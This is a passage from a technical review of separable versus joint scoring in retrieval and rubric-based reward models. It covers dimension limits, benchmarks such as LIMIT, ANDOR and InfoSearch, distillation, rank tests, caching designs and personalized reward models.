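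The consequences depend on the number of competing documents. With 512 dimensions, a relevant document scores on average 3.3 standard deviations above the mean of the irrelevant ones, but the highest of 50,000 irrelevant scores is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above that mean, so the relevant document usually doesn't rank first. With 4,096 dimensions, it averages 9.2 standard deviations above the mean and nearly always ranks first. Dimension therefore matters for this simple design, although the real models with 4,096 dimensions do far worse than random vectors would.

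Reward models usually compare far fewer than 50,000 texts. Among 16 responses, the highest-scoring of the 15 wrong ones is typically only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the same 512-dimensional design would usually rank the right one first. A separable reward model would therefore choose the wrong response from a small group less often than recall on 50,000 documents suggests.

### What fixed document vectors allow

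Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, extended the comparison to 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors from an existing encoder fixed and measured their geometric capacity, which is the highest recall that any choice of query vectors could achieve.

They searched for the best query vector with a ranking support vector machine. For a query with relevant documents p and irrelevant documents r, it chooses the vector u that minimizes

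½‖u‖² + α Σ ξₚᵣ, subject to ⟨u, vₚ − vᵣ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξₚᵣ and ξₚᵣ ≥ 0

where vₚ and vᵣ are document vectors. Each constraint asks a relevant document to outscore an irrelevant one by at least 1, and ξₚᵣ is the amount by which the pair falls short. The constant α sets the penalty for falling short. If every ξₚᵣ is zero, u ranks all the relevant documents first. Otherwise its recall is still a lower bound on the capacity. The method can handle about 500,000 documents in two to four hours, because it adds constraints only as it needs them.

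Wikum and colleagues tested two single-vector encoders, the 768-dimensional DistilBERT and the 2,560-dimensional Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on 20 datasets: LIMIT, 12 from BRIGHT (a benchmark whose queries require reasoning) and 7 from BEIR (a varied collection of search tasks). With both encoders, capacity on held-out queries was above 95 percent on 17 datasets. The exceptions were a set of Stack Overflow questions, the argument-retrieval set Touché, and TREC-COVID, which averages nearly 500 relevant documents per query.

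They then fine-tuned the encoders on some of the queries and tested them on the rest. For a query with k relevant documents, they counted how many of those were in the top k. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT for comparison.

| Datasets | Capacity, held-out queries | Recall, training queries | Recall, held-out queries | Late interaction, held-out queries |
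|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100 | 100 | 6.8 | 99.8 |
| BRIGHT (mean of 12) | 98.1 | 98.2 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
| BEIR (mean of 7) | 94.5 | 81.7 | 42.7 | 35.4 |

Held-out recall was below 50 percent on 17 datasets and below 25 percent on 11. DistilBERT showed the same pattern on BRIGHT, with 95.7 percent on training queries and 14.8 percent on held-out ones. On LIMIT, the single-vector model's 6.8 percent is only slightly above the 4.3 percent expected from ordering the core documents at random.

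The late-interaction model scored near-perfectly on LIMIT but did worse than the single-vector model on BRIGHT, where relevant documents often share few words with the query. Its smaller underlying network may have contributed. Matching individual words helps a lot on LIMIT, whose documents list things people like, but much less when a task requires inference.

The experiment is good evidence that dimension was not the main limit on these datasets, but weaker evidence that the query encoder was the problem. Most of the BRIGHT datasets had fewer than 100 training queries, so poor generalization is unsurprising. Small training sets can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 36.3 percent on held-out financial questions after training on 5,500 others. Wikum and colleagues also note that a different fine-tuning method might have produced better encoders.

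A high capacity also does not mean that the document vectors contain the relevant information. Suppose 50,000 documents had random 768-dimensional vectors, unrelated to their texts. The scaled average of any five would score about 0.45 on each of the five and at most about 0.15 on nearly all the others. The capacity for five relevant documents would therefore be almost 100 percent, but no encoder could learn to produce such averages for new queries. The ranking-SVM test chooses each query vector using the answers, so it measures how well the document vectors are spread out more than what they represent.

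### Testing a reward model's criterion vectors

The method also works for a reward model. The developer freezes the response vectors, finds the criterion vector that best separates responses that meet a criterion from those that don't, and compares it with the vector from the criterion encoder. The only change to the method is that the developer measures both vectors on responses not used in the fitting.

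Without held-out responses, the result could be meaningless. With 16 responses and 512 dimensions, the fitted vector would almost always match the verdicts perfectly, even if they came from coin flips. A developer can check for this by shuffling the verdicts and refitting. If the shuffled verdicts fit equally well, the original fit is not evidence about the criterion.

Suppose a 512-dimensional scorer has to judge whether a response meets the criterion "states a daily maximum". The developer collects 4,000 responses to questions about medicines and gets a verdict on each from a person or a reliable joint judge. The developer then fits a criterion vector to 3,000 of the responses and tests it on the other 1,000. All responses to the same prompt should go into the same set, either fitting or test, so that the test uses only new questions.

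If the fitted vector is right on 92 percent of the held-out responses and the criterion encoder's vector on 71 percent, the response vectors contain information that the encoder fails to use. Training the encoder better might help, and for a criterion that recurs often, the developer could store the fitted vector. The comparison should fit a threshold for each vector, because otherwise a badly placed threshold could be mistaken for a badly chosen direction.

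If instead the fitted vector reaches only 73 percent while a joint judge reaches 95, a better criterion encoder is unlikely to help. The response vectors may lack information about the property, or may encode it in a form that a dot product cannot recover. If a small nonlinear classifier fitted to the same vectors does much better, the information is there. The fitted vector's low score could also mean that 3,000 examples were too few, so the developer should check whether accuracy is still rising as examples are added.

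The test requires many verdicts per criterion, so it is impractical for a criterion that applies to a single conversation unless the developer generates thousands of responses to that conversation's prompt. Testing a sample of recurring criteria would still show where a reward model usually goes wrong.

### When good vectors are hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that good query vectors can exist and be easy to compute even though a large class of learning methods cannot find them. In their artificial task, each query is represented by which of P keywords it contains. There are n documents, one for each possible code of d bits. A hidden rule assigns each query a code too, and each bit of that code is a parity, equal to 1 if the query contains an odd number of keywords from some hidden set. The k relevant documents are those whose codes differ from the query's code in at most a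 fixed number of bits.

Replacing the zeros and ones of each code with +1s and −1s gives suitable vectors. The dot product of two codes is then d minus twice the number of bits in which they differ, so the closest codes score highest. A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute the query's vector if it has the rule.

The theorem concerns learners that use only averages over the training data, called statistical queries, each of which may be wrong by up to τ. Gradient descent nearly fits this description because each step uses an average over a batch of examples, and the theorem applies to it under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

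The proof uses a family of about 2^(P/3)/n hidden rules. Any two of them assign the same code to only one query in n, which is what chance would produce. So for almost every rule, any average the learner measures is within τ of the value it would have if queries and codes were unrelated. Each measurement can rule out at most (n − 1)/τ² rules. Guessing does not help much, because any fixed retrieval method beats random recall by ε under at most k/ε² of the rules. The number of measurements needed therefore grows exponentially with P.

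With 300 keywords and 1,024 documents, a learner that sees only averages accurate to 0.001 needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ measurements to succeed half the time. This difficulty comes entirely from averaging, since a learner that examines individual examples needs only about 600 examples. Each example gives one linear equation for each bit of the code, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations.

The lower bound applies to every retrieval method, including joint scoring and late interaction, so it is not a disadvantage specific to separable scoring. Ordinary criteria are also unlike random parities. Adding "waterproof" to a search for a jacket changes the desired results in roughly the same way whatever else the query contains, and training on averages can pick up such regularities. The theorem proves that high capacity does not guarantee learnability, but it does not explain why the encoders did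 badly on BRIGHT.

### Products that must meet every requirement

Agarwal and colleagues proved that single vectors can need exponentially many dimensions for AND-of-OR criteria, and they based their ANDOR benchmark on these criteria. Its 50,000 documents describe products using 20 categories, such as colour and material, with 20 possible values each. A test query names 7, 8 or 9 categories and several acceptable values for each, and a product is relevant only if it has an acceptable value in every named category.

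Each test query has exactly two relevant products. About 39,000 of the other products are near misses, each built to fail only one, two or three of some query's categories. A scorer therefore can't do well by finding products that match most of a query's categories. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 800 queries with 5 to 7 categories each and included many near misses in the training.

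The most informative comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both a single vector of 2,048 entries and 128-entry vectors for late interaction from the same network. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned both outputs together on the same data. Late interaction then had slightly more than double the single vector's recall at 2, a relative gain of 105 percent. The relative gain was 84 percent at 10 and 62 percent at 100. The fine-tuned single vector performed about as well as late interaction had before fine-tuning.

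Agarwal and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence of a fundamental difference between the two representations. Both use the same network, so differences in pretraining and model size can't explain the result. But late interaction represents a 100-token product description with 12,800 numbers, about six times as many as the single vector has, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having more numbers from the effect of matching vectors one at a time.

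The benchmark also does not separate expressivity from learning. With two relevant products per query, 5 dimensions are enough for correct verdicts on the test queries, just as on LIMIT. The exponential lower bound applies to a far larger table. An encoder that handles every possible ANDOR query might well need more than 2,048 dimensions, but nobody has proved this. Increasing the training queries from 800 to, say, 80,000 would provide more evidence. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest expressivity is the limit, while a shrinking gap would suggest learning is. None of the seven models tested was a joint scorer, so the benchmark does not yet measure what full joint reading would add.

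Artificial tasks such as LIMIT and ANDOR are useful for ruling out explanations because their answers are exact and researchers can change one feature at a time, but they can't show how often the same difficulty occurs in practice. Among the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues tested, performance on LIMIT had no obvious relation to performance on BEIR. Qwen3 Embedding had the best BEIR score and the second-worst LIMIT score.

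The relevant documents for different queries also overlap far more in LIMIT than in ordinary search datasets. On a measure that sums each query's overlap with all the others, LIMIT scores 28.5, while the four other datasets that Weller and colleagues examined score at most 0.6. Rubrics are probably closer to LIMIT than to search in this respect, because a good response meets many criteria at once. Rubrics differ from LIMIT in most other respects, since a response is seldom a list of 48 unrelated facts and its encoder also takes the prompt as input.

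### Returns from longer vectors

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured the effect of dimension on ordinary search queries. They trained a separate encoder for each vector length, using 13 base models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. The lengths ranged from 32 to 28,672 entries. On queries similar to the training data, the loss followed a power law of the form

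loss = δ + C · d^(−α)

where δ, C and α are constants fitted for each base model. The loss is low when the relevant passage scores well above the others. For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, α was 1.76 on the MS MARCO queries, so doubling the dimension divided the part of the loss above δ by about 3.4. Returns therefore diminish quickly.

Increasing the dimension cannot reduce the loss below δ, but larger base models had a lower δ. It fell from 0.128 for the smallest BERT model to 0.018 for the largest, which has 109 million parameters. For a small encoder whose vectors are already long, a larger network is likely to help more than longer vectors. The fit was less reliable for the largest model overall, a newer design with 1 billion parameters, and explained only about half of the variation on MS MARCO.

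Some of the final vectors tested were longer than the encoder could use to express more score patterns. Each encoder averages the network's internal token vectors, which have h entries, and applies a linear map to get the final vector. The rank of the score matrix is therefore at most h + 1, however long the final vector is. The smallest BERT model has h = 128, so lengthening the final vector from 128 to 2,048 dimensions raises the maximum rank only from 128 to 129. If the loss still falls over that range, the longer vectors must be making training easier.

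The power law holds for queries like those in the training data. Longer vectors usually also helped on legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differed from the training data, but the gains were less predictable, and performance fell on some tasks. Criteria written after training may also differ from the training data, so a developer should test longer vectors on new criteria before paying for the extra storage and computation.

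## Separate and joint scoring compared on realistic retrieval tasks

Some search queries set a condition on the document as well as naming a topic, for instance by asking for official sources only. Joint scorers usually handle these queries better than separable ones, although few published comparisons keep model size and training the same. Such queries resemble evaluation criteria closely enough that *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) uses a cross-encoder built for search to evaluate a language model's output, with the task and criteria as the query and the output as the document.

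### Queries that set conditions

InfoSearch is a benchmark of 600 queries. Each query has versions that add a condition on the document's audience, format, language, length, source or keywords, and versions that ask for the opposite. The benchmark's WISE score is positive when documents that meet the condition rise in the ranking for queries that ask for it and fall for queries that ask for the opposite. A negative score means the ranking moved the wrong way.

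In *Every Clause Counts*, Ahmed and Al Musaddiq (2026) compared their own scorer, DMReranker, with published results. For the queries without conditions, the table also gives nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results (at most 100).

| Scorer | nDCG@10, no condition | WISE, average | WISE, audience | WISE, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-mistral (separable) | 78.3 | −16.3 | −7.3 | −44.5 |
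| Llama-3.1-8B (joint) | 74.8 | 14.4 | −6.2 | 38.7 |
| RankZephyr (joint) | 75.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o (joint) | 83.8 | 33.5 | 7.4 | 63.0 |
| DMReranker | 82.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 58.3 |

The separable model ranks ordinary queries better than two of the joint models but responds to conditions in the wrong direction. The comparison is approximate because the separable model searched the whole collection, while the others reordered its top 100 documents. The keyword condition lowers its performance most. The opposite version of that condition excludes a term, and separable encoders tend to handle negation badly.

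Joint scoring helps with some conditions much more than others. The e5-mistral encoder is fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. A related Mistral model, used as a joint scorer on one document at a time, scored 34.5 on keyword and 21.4 on language. On audience and length it scored −8.9 and −12.6, about the same as the separable model.

DMReranker splits the query into a topic and a list of conditions, gets a probability for each from a small judge model, and multiplies the probabilities. Splitting the query instead of asking the same judge one combined question raised the average from 32.9 to 47.6.

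Much of this scorer is separable. For most conditions the judge never sees the query. It describes each document once, with a list of probabilities for fixed options such as the possible audiences, and the score for a condition is the sum of the probabilities of the options it allows. That sum is the dot product of the document's list with a list of ones and zeros. Without these dot products, WISE falls from 52.1 to −1.2 on audience and from 65.2 to −0.9 on source. So separable scores for single conditions, combined by multiplication, did better on these conditions than GPT-4o reading the query and the documents together. But Ahmed and Al Musaddiq wrote the list of attributes with InfoSearch's six conditions in mind, and a condition on anything else needs its own question to the judge.

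Multiplication is also a problem for rewards, where the size of a score matters. Each added condition lowers the score by multiplying it by a number below 1, even if the document meets the condition. DMReranker gets 19.2 and GPT-4o gets 32.1 on a stricter InfoSearch measure that compares raw scores with and without the condition. DMReranker gets 67.0 when the measure is computed from ranks instead.

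### Queries that need reasoning

Results conflict on how well late interaction handles reasoning-heavy search. In *PyLate*, Chaffin and Sourty (2025) cite a late-interaction model that outperforms single-vector models more than 45 times its size. But in the BRIGHT experiments of Wikum and colleagues, late interaction did worse than a much larger single-vector model. The training data may explain the difference. The model that Chaffin and Sourty cite was trained on a large set of queries written to require reasoning, while Wikum and colleagues had few training queries for most datasets.

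Joint scorers also differ widely. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) had 31 systems reorder the same candidates on 35 test sets. Nine were dedicated rerankers, which are joint scorers trained to judge relevance. The other 22 used decision models, which answer any question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. On BRIGHT, 17 of these 22 beat the best dedicated reranker, but on BEIR the dedicated rerankers led by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on ordinary relevance therefore seems to help less on tasks like BRIGHT's, where relevance depends on inference.

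A joint scorer can also do worse than a separable one because it reads too little of a document. Gruber's test sets include German documents of about 8,400 tokens. When the 31 systems read only the first 1,024 tokens, all of them ranked the documents worse than an embedding model did. With 8,192 tokens, 23 ranked them significantly better. A judge that truncates long responses would have the same problem with a criterion that depends on the last paragraph.

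### How much of the gap comes from training

Menon and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the gap between dual encoders, which score separably, and cross-encoders, which score jointly, comes from training and not from the form of the scorer. *Poly-encoders* (2019) had already reported results that pointed this way. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned both forms from the same language model to choose the next line of a conversation. The separable model was right 81.7 percent of the time and the joint model 84.8 percent, a gap of 3.1 points. In validation runs, training the separable model with 511 wrong answers per example instead of 31 raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, from 81.0 to 83.3 percent. On technical-support chats, the two forms were only 0.6 points apart.

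The usual way to improve a separable scorer's training is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a joint scorer. Suppose the joint scorer (the teacher) gives scores t₁, t₂, … to the candidates for one query, and the separable scorer (the student) gives s₁, s₂, …. Both lists become probabilities,

qᵢ = exp(tᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ/T) and pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is a constant that controls how evenly the probability is spread. Training then minimizes Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions agree. A label says only that one candidate is right, while the teacher's probabilities also show how close each wrong candidate came.

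In *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Meta, using a 0.6-billion-parameter language model for both teacher and student. The task was to predict which product a customer would review next. The table shows how often the right product was among the top ten, and how far distillation closed the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher.

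| Products | Separable, no distillation | Separable, distilled | Joint teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 7.15% | 8.25% | 9.57% | 45% |
| Sports | 4.17% | 5.42% | 6.77% | 48% |
| Toys | 9.92% | 10.78% | 12.23% | 37% |

Better training closed a little under half of the gap. The rest is not necessarily due to a limit of the dot product, because the teacher also had an extra training objective, predicting the product's description from the customer's history. The benefit was uneven, and on toys a measure of the top five results fell slightly after distillation.

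Developers of a reward model could use a joint judge as the teacher and several responses to one prompt as the candidates. The student learns only from distinctions that occur among those candidates, so the candidates should include near misses, such as a response that gives the right dose for the wrong drug. Distillation does not remove the bound on the score matrix's rank, because the student still computes a dot product.

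### The rank of a joint scorer's table

How well a separable scorer can imitate a joint one depends partly on the rank of the joint scorer's table of scores. Yadav, Monath and colleagues (2022) computed this rank in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Search for Cross-Encoder Models using Matrix Factorization* for models that match a name in a text to the right encyclopedia entry. Their table had 3,374 names and 10,031 entries.

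One experiment compared two cross-encoders, both of which read the two texts together. The ordinary model condenses the pair into one vector and multiplies it by fixed weights. The variant ends by computing the dot product of one vector from the name's side and one from the entry's side. The ordinary model's table had rank 315 and the variant's had rank 45, but their accuracies were nearly equal, at 65.87 and 65.49 percent.

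The variant's design doesn't force the rank to be low, because each of its two vectors depends on both texts. Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of scores. The ordinary model gives a few entries very high scores and nearly all others low ones. In the extreme case, the table has a 1 for each name's correct entry and 0 elsewhere. If every name has a different correct entry, the rank equals the number of names, although three dimensions are enough to give correct entries positive scores and all others negative ones. A high rank can therefore come from the scale of the scores, without any complicated interaction between the texts.

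A rank of 315 is also lower than the dimension of many separable scorers. A scorer with 512-entry vectors could reproduce the ordinary cross-encoder's whole table, up to small numerical errors, if training produced the right values.

Yadav and colleagues wanted low rank because it lets them fill in most of a table from a few rows and columns. Let R hold the scores of some anchor queries on all items, C the scores of all queries on some anchor items, and W the scores where the two overlap. Then

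S ≈ C W⁺ R

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, a generalization of the ordinary inverse. The approximation is exact if W has the same rank as the full table. It recovered the variant's highest-scoring items better than the ordinary model's. With 500 anchor queries, it also found the variant's top 10, 50 and 100 items more reliably than distilled dual encoders did when every method retrieved equally many items, but not the single top item. In this method a query's vector consists of its joint scores on the anchor items, so a new criterion could get a vector from a judge's verdicts on a few dozen fixed responses.

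### Testing a judge's table

The same test works on a language-model judge. The developer chooses a prompt, or a group of prompts that share the same criteria, and has the judge score every response on every criterion. The resulting table of scores needs more rows and more columns than the dimension being tested, because its rank cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

Filling a table of 1,000 responses by 1,000 criteria takes a million verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, paid $0.063 for 5,003 verdicts from Jev, TypeSafe's decision model. At that price the whole table would cost about $13, though long responses would cost more.

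The judge's probabilities are more useful here than its yes/no verdicts. Each probability p becomes the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), with p kept between, say, 0.01 and 0.99 so that a few extreme entries do not dominate. The developer then subtracts row and column averages, which removes general differences between strict and lenient criteria and between good and bad responses. Standard software computes the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of what remains. The best approximation of rank r misses a share

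(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of the squared variation. Part of that variation is noise in the judge. If the judge fills in the table twice, with slightly different instructions, half the squared difference between the two tables estimates the noise in one of them. A separable scorer doesn't need to reproduce that part.

The last step is to rebuild the table at rank r, add the averages back and count the verdicts that changed. If almost none did, vectors with r + 2 entries, including two for the averages, can represent the judge's verdicts on these texts. If many changed, a different table with the same verdicts might still have a low rank, as the two cross-encoders illustrate. The margin bound of Bangachev and colleagues can then show whether any separable scorer could give those verdicts robustly.

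### Designs in between

Humeau and colleagues proposed the poly-encoder as a compromise. It stores m vectors v₁, …, vₘ for the longer text, which for a reward model would be the response, and one vector g for the shorter text. The score is a weighted average of the m dot products,

s = Σᵢ wᵢ⟨g, vᵢ⟩

with weights wᵢ proportional to exp⟨g, vᵢ⟩. The largest dot product gets the most weight, so the score resembles late interaction with one criterion vector and a softer maximum. The weights depend on the criterion, which frees the score from the rank bound.

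Later work has reduced the storage needed for late interaction, which was introduced with the ColBERT model in 2020. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) describe in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* how ColBERT's successor, ColBERTv2, groups similar vectors and stores only a coarse version of each vector's difference from the centre of its group. Chaffin and Sourty report that merging token vectors can halve the storage without reducing ranking quality.

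Hypencoder, a 2025 design, keeps one vector per document but turns the query into the weights of a small neural network that maps the document vector to a score. This network can solve the parity problem, which a dot product on a plain list of features cannot. For two features q₁ and q₂, each +1 or −1, the function 1 − |q₁ + q₂| is 1 if exactly one feature is present and −1 otherwise, and a network with two hidden units can compute it. The response encoder therefore no longer has to supply the product q₁q₂, though it still has to record both features without having seen the criterion.

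Search engines most often use two stages, in which a separable scorer selects a shortlist and a joint scorer reorders it. The joint scorer cannot recover a correct result that the shortlist omits. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, a shortlist of 64 contained the right entry for 87.95 percent of names, so no cross-encoder reordering that shortlist could get the other 12 percent right.

Two-stage scoring suits best-of-n sampling, because a response that almost meets the criterion usually scores high enough to reach the joint check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, so the joint judge would have to check the verdicts that look uncertain. But binding errors may not look uncertain. A response that swaps the plaintiff and defendant in a debt can score 0.80 where a correct one scores 0.84, and both would easily pass a threshold of 0.5.

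A second judge also helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Rao and Callison-Burch passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to language-model judges. Even when they set the cut-off using the correct answers, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Both stages used joint scoring, but a separable first stage might make errors that a joint judge corrects more often.

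### Reading the response once

A causal language model can score jointly without reprocessing the response for each criterion. If the criterion comes after the prompt and response, their internal states don't depend on it, so the model can compute those states once and cache them. It then processes each criterion separately, and the criterion's tokens attend to the response's cached states at every layer.

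For 16 responses of 1,000 tokens (prompt included) and 20 criteria of 30 tokens, a joint scorer that caches each response processes 16,000 tokens of response and 16 × 20 × 30 = 9,600 tokens of criteria. The total of 25,600 is about 1.5 times the separable scorer's 16,600. Without caching, the joint scorer would process about 20 times as many tokens as the separable scorer, so caching removes most of the computational advantage of separate scoring.

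Caching does not change the scores, apart from rounding. *SharedKV-BT* (2026), which uses a language model to choose an agent's next action from a list, made decisions 1.29 to 2.09 times faster by reusing the cached part of the input. In the timing trials, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the same actions with and without caching.

Like separate and late-interaction scoring, this design encodes the response without the criterion. But the criterion's tokens can attend to any part of the response at every layer and use it in later computation, for example to check a daily total against the single dose, so the rank bound does not apply. The only limitation compared with a model that is given the criterion first is that the response's tokens cannot attend to the criterion.

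Whether a model reads the passage or the query first may matter little. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to reorder 20 passages for each query. Reading each passage before the query gave an nDCG@10 of 0.729 on scientific claims and 0.323 on medical questions. Reading the query first gave 0.721 and 0.328. They treat differences below about 0.02 as weak evidence.

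In the main design, the model reads all 20 passages into one cache and then answers a short question about each. This design scored 0.715 and 0.341. On the scientific claims, it took 614 milliseconds per query, compared with 2,210 for 20 separate calls. In a small trial on a less busy machine, it was only twice as fast as separate calls. A smaller, dedicated cross-encoder scored 0.721 on the same claims in 31 milliseconds, so choosing a smaller joint model can save more time than caching.

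For a 1,000-token response, the cache of an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 entries each would take about 147 megabytes at 16-bit precision, while a 512-entry vector takes one kilobyte. A search engine cannot store that much for each of a billion documents, but a training run can discard the cache once the model has read the rubric.

| Design | Kept for each response | Work for each further criterion |
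|---|---|---|
| Separable | One vector | One dot product |
| Poly-encoder | m vectors | m dot products and a weighted average |
| Hypencoder | One vector | A pass through a small network |
| Late interaction | One vector per token | A dot product for every pair of tokens |
| Joint, with cache | States of every token at every layer | A pass over the criterion's tokens |
| Joint, without cache | Nothing | A pass over both texts |

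Some published speed comparisons leave out caching, which lets a model reuse its processing of repeated text. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) built a judge that reads the response and criterion together but separately encodes the description of each rubric level, such as what earns a 3 out of 5. It took about 28 milliseconds per verdict, however long the descriptions were. A language-model judge that read all five descriptions took 32 milliseconds when each had 10 tokens and 516 when each had 3,000. Caching was switched off for both judges. With caching on and the descriptions at the start of the prompt, the language-model judge would not have to process them again for each response.

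Separate scoring seems to reduce accuracy. Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets of human verdicts, by 1.7 to 14.1 percentage points, although the models also differ in training.

### Several criteria or responses in one pass

A joint model that reads the entire rubric in one pass does not have to write out its scores. *You Only Forward Once* (2025) puts a marker at the end of each requirement and reads the probability of "yes" at each marker. In the example above, this takes 16 × 1,600 = 25,600 tokens, the same as caching. However, later requirements can draw on earlier ones, so a verdict may depend on what else is in the list, whereas caching allows each criterion to be kept separate.

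Scoring several responses together avoids rereading the prompt for each one, which matters most when the prompt contains an image or video. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) joined up to four responses into one input and read off a score at the end of each response. With four responses, this was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them one at a time. On six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 54.0 to 64.8 percent with one base model and from 63.0 to 65.1 percent with another.

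With the second base model, joint scoring scored lower than separate scoring on three image benchmarks that compare two responses. It scored higher on both benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of four, by 9.2 points for images and 6.9 for video. Comparing responses directly may help most when there are several to choose from. However, the joint and separate models were trained with different objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of processing the responses together.

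The order of the responses can affect their scores. In a causal model, a response's score can depend only on that response and the ones before it. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to reduce this bias. Gruber tested a related format, in which one multiple-choice question lists all the candidates. On one dataset, shuffling the candidates lowered one model's nDCG@10 from 0.525 to 0.180 but barely changed another's. A search engine can avoid the problem by listing the candidates in the order its first stage ranked them. Samples from a policy have no such order, so a developer should shuffle them several times and check that the scores agree.

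### Rare hard pairs in an average

Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's pairs are near misses, such as responses with the right facts attached to the wrong things. A scorer that is right on 95 percent of the ordinary pairs and guesses on the near misses averages 94.1 percent accuracy, while one that is right on 95 percent of both averages 95.0 percent. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone could easily produce that 0.9-point difference. On a separate test of 200 near misses, the two scorers would be about 45 points apart.

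InfoSearch shows the same effect with real models. GPT-4o is 5.5 points ahead of e5-mistral on queries without conditions, but almost 50 points ahead on WISE. GPT-4o's average of 33.5 includes 63.0 on keywords and 7.4 on audience, so even on a benchmark of conditions, an average can hide a type of condition that a scorer nearly always fails to apply.

Labels from a language-model judge can also hide errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the verdicts on which Jev was most confident but disagreed with human raters. Other language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. If a joint judge supplies the labels for testing another scorer, errors they share count as correct answers. The near misses in a test set therefore need human labels or must be built so that the right verdict is known in advance.

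## Text reward models that separate response from criterion

Several text reward models already compute scores as dot products of separate vectors, but most do so to predict what a particular person will like. The score is

r(x, y, u) = ⟨φ(x, y), w(u)⟩

where φ turns the prompt and response into a short list of numbers and w(u) is a list of weights for user u. The user takes the place of the criterion. Training fits the weights to the user's choices between pairs of responses, so nobody has to write down what the user wants.

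### Models of individual users

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, with a layer of d outputs. They trained the whole network on choices labelled with the user who made them. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only d weights, one per output, are learned. This is a logistic regression, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

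They tested the method on simulated users, each of whom likes or dislikes 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices by a new user, a model with 32 features predicted about 70 percent of the user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. This comparison favours the separable model, because the simulated preferences are exactly weighted sums of properties, and a language model is unlikely to infer that a user chooses texts by properties such as the number of adverbs. In a more realistic test, with other reward models as the users, reward features matched or beat a model without personal weights in most cases.

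Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, start from a table of choices with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. They factorize the table to get initial weights and features, then refine both by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The method needs many users to judge the same pair. PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, lacks this overlap, so they used a language model to simulate PRISM participants and generate 50 judgments per prompt. They also recruited 28 volunteers and fitted each person's weights to 15 choices. The volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 57 to 77).

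*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a reward model frozen and learns a linear map from its 4,096-entry vector to a small number of basis scores. Each user's weights on these scores are non-negative and add up to 1. On PRISM, the paper reports 71.0 percent accuracy for new users, compared with 61.0 percent for a linear model that gives everyone the same scores. The ten-point gain is surprising because the new users had supplied fewer than four training choices each on average.

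A formatting error explains at least part of LoRe's reported results. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which response had been rejected. Fixing this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than the frozen reward model alone. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected their published results, but the size of the effect is unclear because the published accuracy was 71 percent, not 98.

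### Personal weights that add nothing

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. Weights can be negative, so two users can disagree about the same feature. The researchers fitted the model to PRISM and to 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The median user had 15 response pairs in PRISM's test data and 225 in the Community Alignment sample.

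On Community Alignment, the new model's accuracy was about 67 percent, compared with 64 percent for the frozen reward model and 61 percent for the corrected LoRe, which had fitted 99.5 percent of its training pairs and so had mostly memorized them. Setting every personal part to zero changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the whole improvement came from the shared weights, which amount to a better ordinary reward model. Fitting personal weights for new users did not help either. With five choices per user, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, about the size of the experiment's noise.

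The method can find personal preferences that researchers build into the data. On simulated users, each user's own weights predicted 91 percent of choices, while a single shared set of weights predicted 52 percent. In another test, Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's response vectors so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent.

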